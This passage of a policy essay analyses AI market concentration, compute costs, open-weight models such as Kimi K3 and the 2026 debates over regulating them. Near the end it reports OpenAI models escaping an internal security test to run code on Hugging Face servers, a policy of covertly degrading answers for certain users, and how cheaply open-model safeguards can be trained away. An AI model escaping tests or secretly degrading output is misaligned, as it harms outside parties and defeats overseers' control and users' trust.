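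In a *natural monopoly*, one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. Two companies that train equally good models spend 2*F* instead of *F*, so in this example competition costs an extra $1 billion a year. That could easily be worth it, because the second company holds down prices and, according to the accelerationists' own theory, tries things the first one wouldn't. But customers who pick the cheapest supplier have no reason to pay for the second company's training run.

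The number of companies that can survive depends on how fast the market grows relative to training costs. If customers together pay *M* a year more than it costs to serve them, and each company spends *F* a year on training, at most *M*/*F* companies can cover their training costs. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 3.09 a year. Suppose a market can support twelve companies today, *M* doubles every year and *F* grows at the estimated rate. The market could support five companies after two years and two after four. If *M* grew fourfold a year instead, the market could support more companies every year. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether *M* or *F* would grow faster.

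Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than threefold a year. In August 2026 Bloomberg put its *run rate*, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $65 billion. As Kahn relays the story, that was up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Anthropic also reportedly had positive adjusted operating income in its latest quarter, though "adjusted" income usually leaves out some expenses. All these figures rest on unnamed sources. If they are roughly right, the market can already pay for more than one frontier laboratory, which supports the accelerationists. But one company's growth is weak evidence about whether a tenth or twentieth laboratory could survive.

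### Chips, data and people

AI companies spend so much on compute because of *scaling laws*, the regular patterns by which a model's performance improves with more training compute. According to Korinek and Vipra, these patterns make huge investments less risky. Leading laboratories increased the compute used to train their frontier models about fourfold a year over fifteen years. The compute for Google's Gemini Ultra, trained in 2023, cost an estimated $130 million. If spending kept growing 3.09-fold a year, a frontier model would cost about $12 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra warn that no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever. If spending levels off, companies behind the leaders will have a better chance of catching up.

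Money alone doesn't secure enough chips. Most chips still depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, whose machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. A Wells Fargo report estimated in February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that most AI companies train on. That estimate is old and excludes other types of chip, such as the ones Google designs for its own models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a high market share doesn't prove a lack of competition, since an efficient company may have won more customers. Nvidia's share therefore doesn't show that it can charge whatever it likes. But a company that designs its own chips to avoid relying on Nvidia also needs access to one of the few factories that can make them.

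High profits on scarce chips encourage other companies to make more of them. Governments are also paying for new factories. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion from the United States, €43 billion from the European Union and $47.5 billion in China's latest fund. If these programmes work, state spending will have made the hardware supply chain less concentrated.

Scarce chips go to whoever can pay the most. In a podcast conversation introduced in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the host Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel expect the two companies to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. More compute can then lead to better models, which bring in more revenue to spend on compute. They also expect total capital spending on AI to pass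 $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and they could not settle whether anything would counter centralization. Their forecast would fail if the laboratories' revenue stalled or somebody found a way to train good models with far fewer chips.

Data is another advantage for large companies. Developers are running out of good public text, which makes the enormous private collections of companies like Google and Meta more valuable. Websites have also begun to block the programs that gather training data. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. A new company therefore can't collect everything an early one could. It can generate artificial training data instead, but that takes compute, which brings back the first problem. Data from a company's own users matters less than people often assume. Korinek and Vipra describe work by Joshua Gans showing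 that if each batch of data adds less than the last, a company that is behind can gain more from additional data than the leader does.

The data market can also concentrate wealth beyond the AI laboratories. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) explain in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing. Journalists and scientists then earn little from what AI companies extract from their work, while companies with enough capital to gather and process everybody's work profit. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", financial and informational power ends up with very few owners or only one. This outcome is speculative, but it would result from competition, without a regulator's involvement.

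Researchers tend to go where the compute is. The best also like to work with each other, so a newcomer usually has to pay a premium to lure them away from the leading companies. The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% by 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next generation.

### Signs of competition

Despite these advantages, OpenAI's lead shrank after 2023. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft that September, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. A little over a year later, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. By these scores, users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time, and to fourth-placed Anthropic's 58% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its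 founding. Korinek and Vipra took this to show that the market was open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", though few people could afford to.

The lead has kept changing since then. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a count of lead changes by Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into an index of models' capabilities. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed 17 times, and the median leading model held it for about seven weeks. No model after GPT-4 has led for much longer than three months.

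This is the best evidence that effective accelerationists have for their claim about competition, because in a natural monopoly the leader should change less often. But Epoch counts models, so a company that overtook its own model would presumably add to the total without any change in who held power. The count would also be the same whether five or fifty companies were trading places. In early September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs another index, ranked Anthropic first among laboratories, OpenAI second and Meta third. All three had already been in the top ten in November 2024. So the leaders compete hard with one another, but it has become hard to find a newcomer among them.

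Prices have also fallen quickly. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates from a16z and Epoch AI that the price of a given level of capability falls to a tenth or a thirteenth every year. Text from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens (pieces of words) in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 at a fraction of its rivals' prices, and within a week it was second among the 105 models that Epoch tracked. Nvidia's market value fell by $589 billion on 27 January, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

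Cheap access to last year's capability helps nearly everyone who uses AI, but it does less to limit the power of a company with this year's best model, because the cost of reaching the frontier has been rising. The estimates describe only a fixed level of capability.

A price war can come before a monopoly. In 2024, many observers thought AI companies charged barely enough to cover the cost of running their models. If two companies in the earlier example each had 50 million customers and cut their prices to $50, each would lose the whole $1 billion it had spent on training. Each might accept such losses for years in the hope of outlasting the other. Korinek and Vipra point out that many online platforms went through such a period in the early 2000s, and that the few survivors then earned monopoly profits. AI lacks one of the forces that helped those platforms dominate, since ChatGPT doesn't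 become much more useful to someone when her friends join it. But people who are used to one model are reluctant to switch, and a company that has built its software around a model may find switching expensive.

Nicolas accepts that models are becoming interchangeable but still expects the laboratories to capture a great deal of value. He compares models to email and the web, which run on open standards that anyone can use, yet the industries built on them are highly concentrated.

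### The argument between Baker and Amodei

Many of these points came up in a public argument in August 2026, which began when Gavin Baker repeated on the All-In podcast the second-hand claim about Anthropic becoming the only private company in the world. Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* reports that Sholto Douglas, who leads technical infrastructure work at Anthropic, called the claim completely false. He pointed to a January essay in which Amodei named the concentration of economic power as a major worry.

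Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight" but didn't drop his criticism. He said several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it matched what Amodei says in public. In Baker's view, someone who calls AI dangerous enough to regulate is asking for a few chosen companies and politicians to control it. Many people found the story believable, which reflects Amodei's reputation but isn't evidence that he said it. Kahn notes that Sacks complained that Amodei never directly addressed the claim himself.

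Douglas answered that even completely open models would not remove the inequality if a few well-funded laboratories still owned most of the compute. Amodei joined the discussion on Saturday 15 August with a long post on X. The Code/X Archive has a copy, and *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes a matching passage. Amodei called the choice between regulated concentration and wide distribution a false one. He wrote that power over AI gathers in few hands because of how the technology itself works, particularly the scaling laws, and that regulation isn't the cause. He thought open weights help somewhat but mostly shift power towards whoever has the most compute and chips, roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware companies.

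This explanation is convenient for Anthropic, because critics have less reason to blame the company's lobbying if scaling laws concentrate power. But it also makes Anthropic one of the companies that people should worry about, and Korinek and Vipra, who have no laboratory to defend, reached a similar conclusion. Amodei may overstate how much the scaling laws explain alone. They describe diminishing returns, in which each further improvement takes a larger multiple of compute, so a company with a tenth of the leader's chips might not be far behind. Power concentrates when a small difference in quality is worth a lot, for example because programmers pay much more for the model that makes the fewest mistakes, and its developer can spend the extra revenue on the next model.

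Amodei defended regulation by arguing that fair institutions can decentralize power. He said courts can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. The comparison works if the institution is fair. Stigler's followers doubt that regulators are, and a new AI agency wouldn't have centuries of precedent and a system of appeals to keep it fair. Baker's claim that regulation always concentrates power is just as hard to defend, since a rule that binds only the largest companies can limit what they do without restricting their smaller rivals.

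### Can the leader run away?

Korinek and Vipra describe a force that earlier technology markets lacked. A laboratory with better models can use them to speed up its own research, which gives it a better model still. Unless progress becomes harder too quickly, this *intelligence feedback loop* could move the leader further ahead until it dominated the market. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model for such research, which would slow the loop only slightly.

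Verdon's hope that rivals will stay close depends on steady exponential growth. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he contrasted this with a "hyperbolic singularity", which he didn't expect. If a laboratory's capability is *x*, exponential growth means d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. Two laboratories with the same *k* keep the same ratio, so a leader who is 11% ahead stays 11% ahead. In hyperbolic growth, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², and capability would become infinite in a finite time. If that time is ten years for the leader, and a rival starts with 90% of the leader's capability, the leader is about twice as capable as the rival after nine years and about twelve times as capable some five weeks before the ten years are up. Physical limits would stop capability from becoming infinite, but a small early lead could be decisive long before growth reached those limits.

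Verdon may well be right that there will be no singularity, but rivals will stay close only if they also grow at the same rate. Suppose two laboratories start equally capable, and the leader's capability doubles every four months because it has better tools, while its rival's doubles every five. Both grow exponentially, but after two years the leader is 2.3 times as capable as its rival, which needs another six months to reach that level.

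His own explanation of the exponential contains a version of the feedback loop. He said that successful AI adds value to society, so society puts more people and resources into it, which produces more success. This process speeds everyone up if those resources are spread over the whole field, but it makes the field more concentrated if investors and customers favour whoever is ahead.

Fridman raised this worry with Verdon, comparing advanced AI to the Manhattan Project, which nobody could have repeated in a basement. Verdon himself had left Google's parent company, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and started building with about $100,000 of GPUs. He wants to keep open models close behind the leading ones. He also wants to change the hardware, because anyone who attacked, monopolised or took over a single link in the supply chain from ASML to Nvidia could "capture the space".

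His company, Extropic, is meant to relieve that problem by running AI on a chip that uses the random physical fluctuations ordinary chips suppress. If it worked, laboratories would have an alternative to Nvidia. He has a financial interest in describing the bottleneck this way, but independent researchers describe it similarly. A new design might not end the dependence on TSMC or ASML, since someone still has to manufacture the chips. And if Extropic's chips were far better than everyone else's, the company would itself become a bottleneck. Power would stay dispersed only if several companies sold good alternatives.

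### When rules and scale both concentrate power

If scale concentrates AI power by itself, defeating a safety rule prevents only the concentration that the rule would have added. Most paperwork would add very little. At the earlier estimate of $1.4 billion for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a compliance cost of $2 million a year is 0.14% of the price of one run, and even $50 million is less than 4%. Hardly anyone who could afford to train such a model would give up because of the required tests and reports.

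For a newcomer, waiting for approval could be much worse than paying for paperwork. The median leading model stays on top for about seven weeks, so a model that waited 90 days for approval might be outdated by the time it went on sale. If every company waited equally long, their order wouldn't change, but an agency might clear familiar laboratories faster because it already knew their staff and testing methods. Accelerationists are right to contest rules that could allow such differences.

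Concentration also makes capture of government easier. Three companies can agree on what they want from a government more easily than three hundred, and they have more money to spend on getting it. Fortune (2026) cites a *Financial Times* estimate that record investment in AI added $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025. A government that wants the best AI for its army or tax office has few suppliers to choose from. The alliance of companies and officials that Verdon fears could therefore grow out of ordinary contracts, even without a safety law.

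Vincent and colleagues think that an uncorrected market would concentrate power, and that AI companies have too much political influence for regulation alone to prevent it. They want writers, researchers and other producers of information to bargain with AI companies as a group. But independent producers who agree on terms together may break antitrust law, so this plan also needs governments to clarify or change the rules.

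An accelerationist who wants many competitors may need the state to do more than enforce liability through the courts. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a rival AI startup, Inflection, and paid it $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other startups that year. Each deal left the field with one fewer independent team, and safety rules played no part. Korinek and Vipra think a major cause was the cost of training, which only a few companies could keep paying. They want antitrust authorities to examine such deals even when they aren't called mergers.

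## How open models spread power, and what limits them

Effective accelerationists expect open models to offset the advantages of scale. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best closed one (5), the company that owns the best one has less power over everyone else. This is partly right, but a set of weights doesn't include most of what a laboratory needs to stay at the frontier, and few organizations publish models that come close to it.

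### What people get when they download a model

Once a company has downloaded an open model, a government can forbid the company to use it, but neither the government nor the developer can switch it off. In June 2026, US export controls made Anthropic suspend its best models. Fortune (2026) reported that the suspension had shown customers, especially in Europe, the risk of relying on such models for anything essential, and that many more American companies were now talking about open models.

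A downloaded model can also keep data private. A hospital that runs one on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to a supplier or let the supplier see what its doctors ask.

Researchers can study an open model's weights and watch what happens inside it as it works, whereas customers of a closed model see only its answers. Access to weights helps less than access to source code, because a programmer can read code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. thezvi passes on a suggestion that laboratories let outside researchers study the weights without publishing them. That would keep much of the scientific benefit, but the researchers would still need the laboratory's permission.

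Users can change an open model too. A law firm can train it further on contracts, and a criminal can remove its safeguards. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, expects nearly every business to make specialised versions, though he thinks this will take a long time (Interconnects' *Kimi K3*).

Even people who never download a model can gain, because open models limit what closed developers can charge. Suppose a customer values a task at *V*ₒ when an open model does it and at *V*꜀ when a better, closed model does it, and that running the open model costs *c*. The most the customer will pay for the closed model is

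*P* = *c* + (*V*꜀ − *V*ₒ)

If an open model's work is worth $8 to a customer and costs $3, and a closed model's work is worth $10, the closed developer can charge up to $5 before the open model becomes the better deal. If the open model's work is worth only $4, that limit rises to $9. Open models therefore hold prices down most for routine work, where they come closest to matching closed ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that by July companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones. But in *On Kimi K3*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, the writer says that for much of his own use he would pay ten times the base price to get the best closed models.

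### What it takes to run Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that users preferred K3 to the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). By late August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) counted K3 among the open models that can do much of the paid coding work on which Anthropic built its business.

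K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot divided them into 896 groups called "experts", and the model uses only 16 of these for each token, or about 50 billion parameters by thezvi's estimate. This saves a lot of arithmetic but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts, so the machine has to keep them all ready.

At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory holds about a fifteenth of that, so running the model would take at least 16 chips to leave some room for users' text. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, 16 of them cost about $560,000 a year. Storing each parameter in half a byte would roughly halve the bill, perhaps with some loss of quality.

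Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. If three-quarters of a customer's tokens are ones the model reads, the average price is $6 per million, and renting those 16 chips becomes cheaper only above 90 billion tokens a year. Most people will therefore use K3 through a company that hosts it. They can choose between hosts, which gives them more freedom than a closed model does, but they still depend on the owners of data centres. Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Much smaller open models run on a good laptop, but they are much less capable than the best models.

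Downloading K3's weights also doesn't give someone the training data, computing cluster or staff that Moonshot would need to build its next model. They can fine-tune K3 or use it to write training examples for another model, but this doesn't replace a new training run at the frontier, which now costs billions of dollars.

Open developers may need closed ones. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale and using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Lambert thinks distillation explains at most a relatively small part of K3's quality. But if Kratsios is even partly right about the distillation, some of K3's ability came from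 the kind of company that open models are supposed to restrain.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its capabilities index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

Other estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored as well on an Artificial Analysis index as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. In September, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, the institute found a similar lag in cyber skills. Lambert put K3 three to five months behind, while thezvi thought it was at least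 four months behind and most likely six.

Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn a four-month gap into nearly eight months, though companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also thinks open models can look strong yet cope less well with unfamiliar tasks (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). He has a commercial reason to think so, but the private test results support his view.

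These comparisons also leave out models that laboratories keep to themselves or share with a few partners. When Moonshot announced K3, the model was still behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April without releasing it to the public.

A lag of a few months matters more when AI improves faster, or as thezvi puts it, "the months are denser now". Suppose capability means the length of task that a model can complete, and that it doubles at a steady rate. An open model then has this share of the leader's capability:

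| Capability doubles every | Four months behind | Seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |
| 4 months | 50% | 30% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |

Open developers could stay a constant four months behind and still lose most of their ability to check the leader, so Verdon's condition that open models stay "not too far behind" can't be a fixed number of months. Lambert strongly supports open models but doesn't want the gap to vanish, because he thinks a lead of several months for closed models gives society time to prepare for each new capability before everybody has it.

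### Howard's warning and Konwinski's commons

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes the fullest early case for giving everyone complete access to AI models. It responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models, and many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because none of them can be made incapable of harm. He argued that a regulator who wants to guarantee safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and let people use it only through a restricted service like ChatGPT. The few people with full access would then have much more power than everyone else, and the difference would grow as AI improves.

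Howard didn't think such a restriction would last. Rich companies and governments could train their own models, which he thought cost around $100 million at the time. Criminals could steal the weights or bribe someone to copy them, and ambitious people could seek jobs at the laboratories and agencies that controlled access, so the rule would mainly bind the law-abiding public. He thought the damage would be tolerable if AI stopped improving. But if it became as powerful as safety advocates expect, a few groups could become stronger than any state, and he warned that such differences in power have historically led to violence.

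Some of the concern about centralized control has held up well. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a policy that allowed Anthropic to secretly make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski was most bothered that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

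But the inequality that Howard blames on regulation already exists without it. No law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to keep its weights secret. Howard himself explains how good models help their owners build better ones, and how Google's products bring it more data. Publishing every model would help, but someone who could afford to run one copy of K3 would still be much less powerful than a company that could run a million.

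He also wants governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development, because a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. He would hold people liable for harmful uses, make them disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers. An incident in July 2026 showed a gap in this plan. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal security test and run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing open models. Stout takes the incident as a reason to make laboratories improve their own security before anyone restricts open models. The incident supports his point, but it also shows that a laboratory can harm outsiders during its own testing, which rules about commercial products wouldn't cover.

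Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He proposes a research commons, where scientists from many institutions would share computing power, strong models and technical staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Unlike the release of a model's weights, the commons would give outsiders some of the means to build the next model.

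He admits that a commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest laboratories, though he hopes scarcity would push researchers towards ideas that richer teams overlook. The commons would probably still trail the frontier in most areas. Someone would also have to decide which projects got chips and whether to publish a dangerous result, so researchers would still need permission for some things. But scientists could have more say in those decisions than they do at a private company.

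### The fight over Chinese models in July 2026

K3's arrival set off a dispute among people who usually agree about AI. The next day Sacks called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had come so close to the frontier. He told Axios that America could still win if it avoided "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture".

On the same day Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on strategy at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in AI. In his remarks, which thezvi reproduces in full, he said a world dominated by such models might end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. He also recalled accelerationists asking him, while he was in government, to support a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that startups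 could train models cheaply and give them away.

Ball then predicted that the Trump administration would discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Agencies would only need to issue vague warnings, for example about possible hidden flaws, and regulated companies would stay away. The AI Daily Brief reported that Sacks called this "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable. thezvi insists that Ball was only making a prediction. But Ball had described the tactic as the administration's "best strategy", so people understandably took it as advice, especially since Ball worked for a company that would benefit.

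His point about deceleration is awkward for effective accelerationists, who want AI to be both fast and decentralized. In Interconnects, Lambert agrees with Ball about the economics. Strong open models cut the profits of closed laboratories, which then have less to invest and find it harder to raise money. Lambert welcomes this because it spreads power and gives people more time to deal with new capabilities. Stout replies that free substitutes pose little threat if customers still value frontier models, and that if they don't, customers have decided those models aren't worth the price.

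How much an open model hurts a frontier laboratory depends partly on how long it takes to catch up. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on training and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until an open model catches up. With an eight-month lead it earns $1.6 billion, enough to pay for another model, but with a four-month lead it earns $800 million, less than it spent on training. Ball had made a similar point in a June essay that Willison (2026) quotes, writing that competition squeezes a model's profit margins a few months after release. Stout is right that an open rival doesn't destroy the frontier business at once, but if open models follow closely enough, they could slow the progress that accelerationists want.

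Stout's better answer to the charge of communism is that private companies have long helped pay for free software such as Linux because they earn money from products built on it. But few companies can afford to give away something that costs billions of dollars, and advocates of open AI keep asking for public money. Subsidizing computing power would still be far from having the state provide everyone's AI.

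Some officials considered going much further than Ball had predicted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation. Axios reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, and that it had earlier considered making American companies that host such models liable for security breaches.

On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but asked politicians to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia,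 Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, and later OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic.

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop attackers, who would ignore the ban. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

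Those tests might still keep the best open models off the market. Examiners have to assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards, so an open model could fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes. Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether open models are riskier, and he thinks new training methods might make them safer. thezvi believes that open models at the frontier are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. If he is right, compulsory testing would amount to a ban on open models above some level of capability.

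thezvi also dismissed the letter as self-interested. Many of its signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications, and their customers will buy more of these if AI models are cheap, much as cheap petrol helps to sell cars. He quotes a joke by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, who said he couldn't wait for Microsoft to open up Windows. These motives don't make the companies wrong about competition, and Anthropic's interests point the other way. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi thought nearly everyone involved was being opportunistic and keeping the debate shallow on purpose (Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*).

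A ban on Chinese models would fit the theory of regulatory capture better than most safety bills do. Stout points out that it would legally protect a few American companies from competition. But the officials who pushed for it were worried about China and intellectual property, while Amodei and thezvi, who both want safety rules, opposed it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither imposed a general ban nor put the Chinese developers on its export blacklist.

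### Who pays for the next open model

A developer that gives away its weights still has to pay for training, so it needs a reason to publish them. Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models and has an obvious reason to, since it sells chips and people need chips to run any model. Mistral has released some models openly, kept others for paying customers, and sold companies help with using both.

Meta has changed course more than once. It meant to share its first Llama model only with researchers, but the weights leaked. Meta published later versions openly. By July 2026 its strongest model, Muse Spark 1.1, was closed. That month Mark Zuckerberg again argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that openness makes people safer.

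Lambert, who has visited several Chinese laboratories, says they have published their weights mostly for practical reasons. They needed users, attention and feedback, particularly from Silicon Valley. Ball adds that few people would pay for a Chinese model that trails the frontier, and that China lacks the chips to serve many customers itself. These are motives for companies that are behind, and a laboratory that took the lead would have more to gain from charging for its best model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

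*Dumping* is when a company sells below cost to ruin its rivals and raises prices later. Stout doubts that free models could be a form of dumping, because nobody can raise the price of weights that people already have. But a developer could keep its next model closed. Lambert thinks Chinese economic planners want wide adoption now and profits later, as they did with cars and solar panels.

The Chinese government can also withdraw its support for open models. In July Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI. On 16 October two ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI technology, and exporters must register while the rules are still a draft (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)). The reported criteria include training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models (Shivam's *How China's proposed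 AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026)). K3 and the open model that Alibaba announced days later both have more than two trillion parameters. The controls mostly wouldn't cover online access, so foreigners could still use the best Chinese models but might no longer be able to download them.

The US government is also restricting the supply. In November, BIS (2026), the agency in charge of American export controls, issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that American laboratories were also cracking down on methods that Chinese developers had relied on.

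The open models that people already have are decentralized in an important sense, because thousands of independent users can keep running and changing them. But the best new ones come from a handful of Chinese companies that answer to their government and need chips that another government controls. If those companies stopped publishing and nobody replaced them, a four-month lag behind the leader would grow to about sixteen months within a year. With capability doubling every four months, open models would fall from half of the leader's capability to a sixteenth. Accelerationists who rely on open models as a safeguard therefore have good reason to want more publishers, in more countries and with different sources of money, even if some has to come from governments.

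## Whether wide access makes AI safer or more dangerous

Finding more publishers for open models is a good idea only if wide access to AI is safer than restricted access (6). Effective accelerationists gave few reasons for this claim in 2023, but it grew out of a respected, long-standing argument in computer security that defenders do best when everybody can see the code. That argument applies fairly well to the use of AI in cyberattacks but badly to its use in biological weapons.

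### Many defenders

Open-source programmers often say that if enough people read a program, somebody will find every serious flaw. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of spotting a given flaw. The chance that at least one reader spots it is 63% with a hundred independent readers and 99% with five hundred. Whoever finds the flaw can publish a fix that everyone else can easily copy.

In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door that somebody had hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, and he reported it before most of those systems had installed the bad version. But the Heartbleed flaw went unreported for about two years, until 2014, in public code that a large part of the web relied on for encryption and hardly anyone was paid to read.

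Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that wide access to AI can make people safer. He considers it the best way to let defenders secure their own sites, and he wants people to use their AIs to check one another's. He thinks that several competing closed laboratories are already much less risky than one, and that open models reduce the danger of monopoly further. Naam says he would change his mind if there were evidence that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. Many safety advocates think future models could, so they disagree with him more about the technology than about the value of sharing it.

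Attackers also read code to look for flaws. If nine in ten of the people looking are honest, and all of them are equally able, honest people will be the first to find about 900 of every 1,000 flaws, and attackers will still be first to about 100. Giving everyone a better model speeds up both sides and leaves these shares unchanged. A laboratory can improve defenders' odds by giving them its best model early, but it will probably pick large software companies, and a small hospital would have to wait. Naam's argument is most persuasive for defenders like that hospital.

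### Releases that nobody can reverse

When programmers fixed Heartbleed, website owners installed the fix because the flaw endangered them. People who misuse an AI model have no such reason to switch to a safer version, because they want the dangerous ability. The developer of an open model can publish an improved version but can't withdraw the old one.

The safeguards on an open model are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies that host models can add filters and watch for suspicious customers. Someone who runs a model at home can leave out the filters and cheaply train the model to stop refusing.

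Mistakes do more damage when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the developer's tests missed an ability that criminals would use to do $100 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after two months, the expected damage is $4 million. If it publishes the weights and defences take five years to catch up, the expected damage is $120 million. The benefits of publishing may still be larger, but the developer ought to want much stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before hosting the model. It could get some of that evidence by hosting the model for a few months first. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model.

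A fair comparison of open and closed models has to include the ways closed models also fail. Users sometimes find prompts that get them to answer dangerous questions, and the theft of a closed model's weights would be just as permanent as a deliberate release.

### Compared with what people can already do

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger that open models add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. One way to write it is

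Marginal risk = *N*₁*p*₁*D*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀*D*₀

where *N* is the number of people who attempt an attack, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* is the average damage from a success. The subscript 1 refers to a world with the open model and 0 to a world without it. If a model explains how to do something harmful, but a library book explains it just as well, the model may hardly change any of these numbers.

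Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show how much risk the open model adds, and consider how people could defend against that added risk. They found that much earlier research on misuse had skipped some of these steps. When they worked through two cases, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Their conclusion about software flaws was based on the models of early 2024, which were far worse at programming than today's.

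The method can miss accumulated risk when developers apply it to one release at a time. Suppose each new open model makes some attack 7% more likely to succeed than the last one did. Each increase is small, but ten of them roughly double the attack's chance of success. Researchers can avoid this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools people had in 2022.

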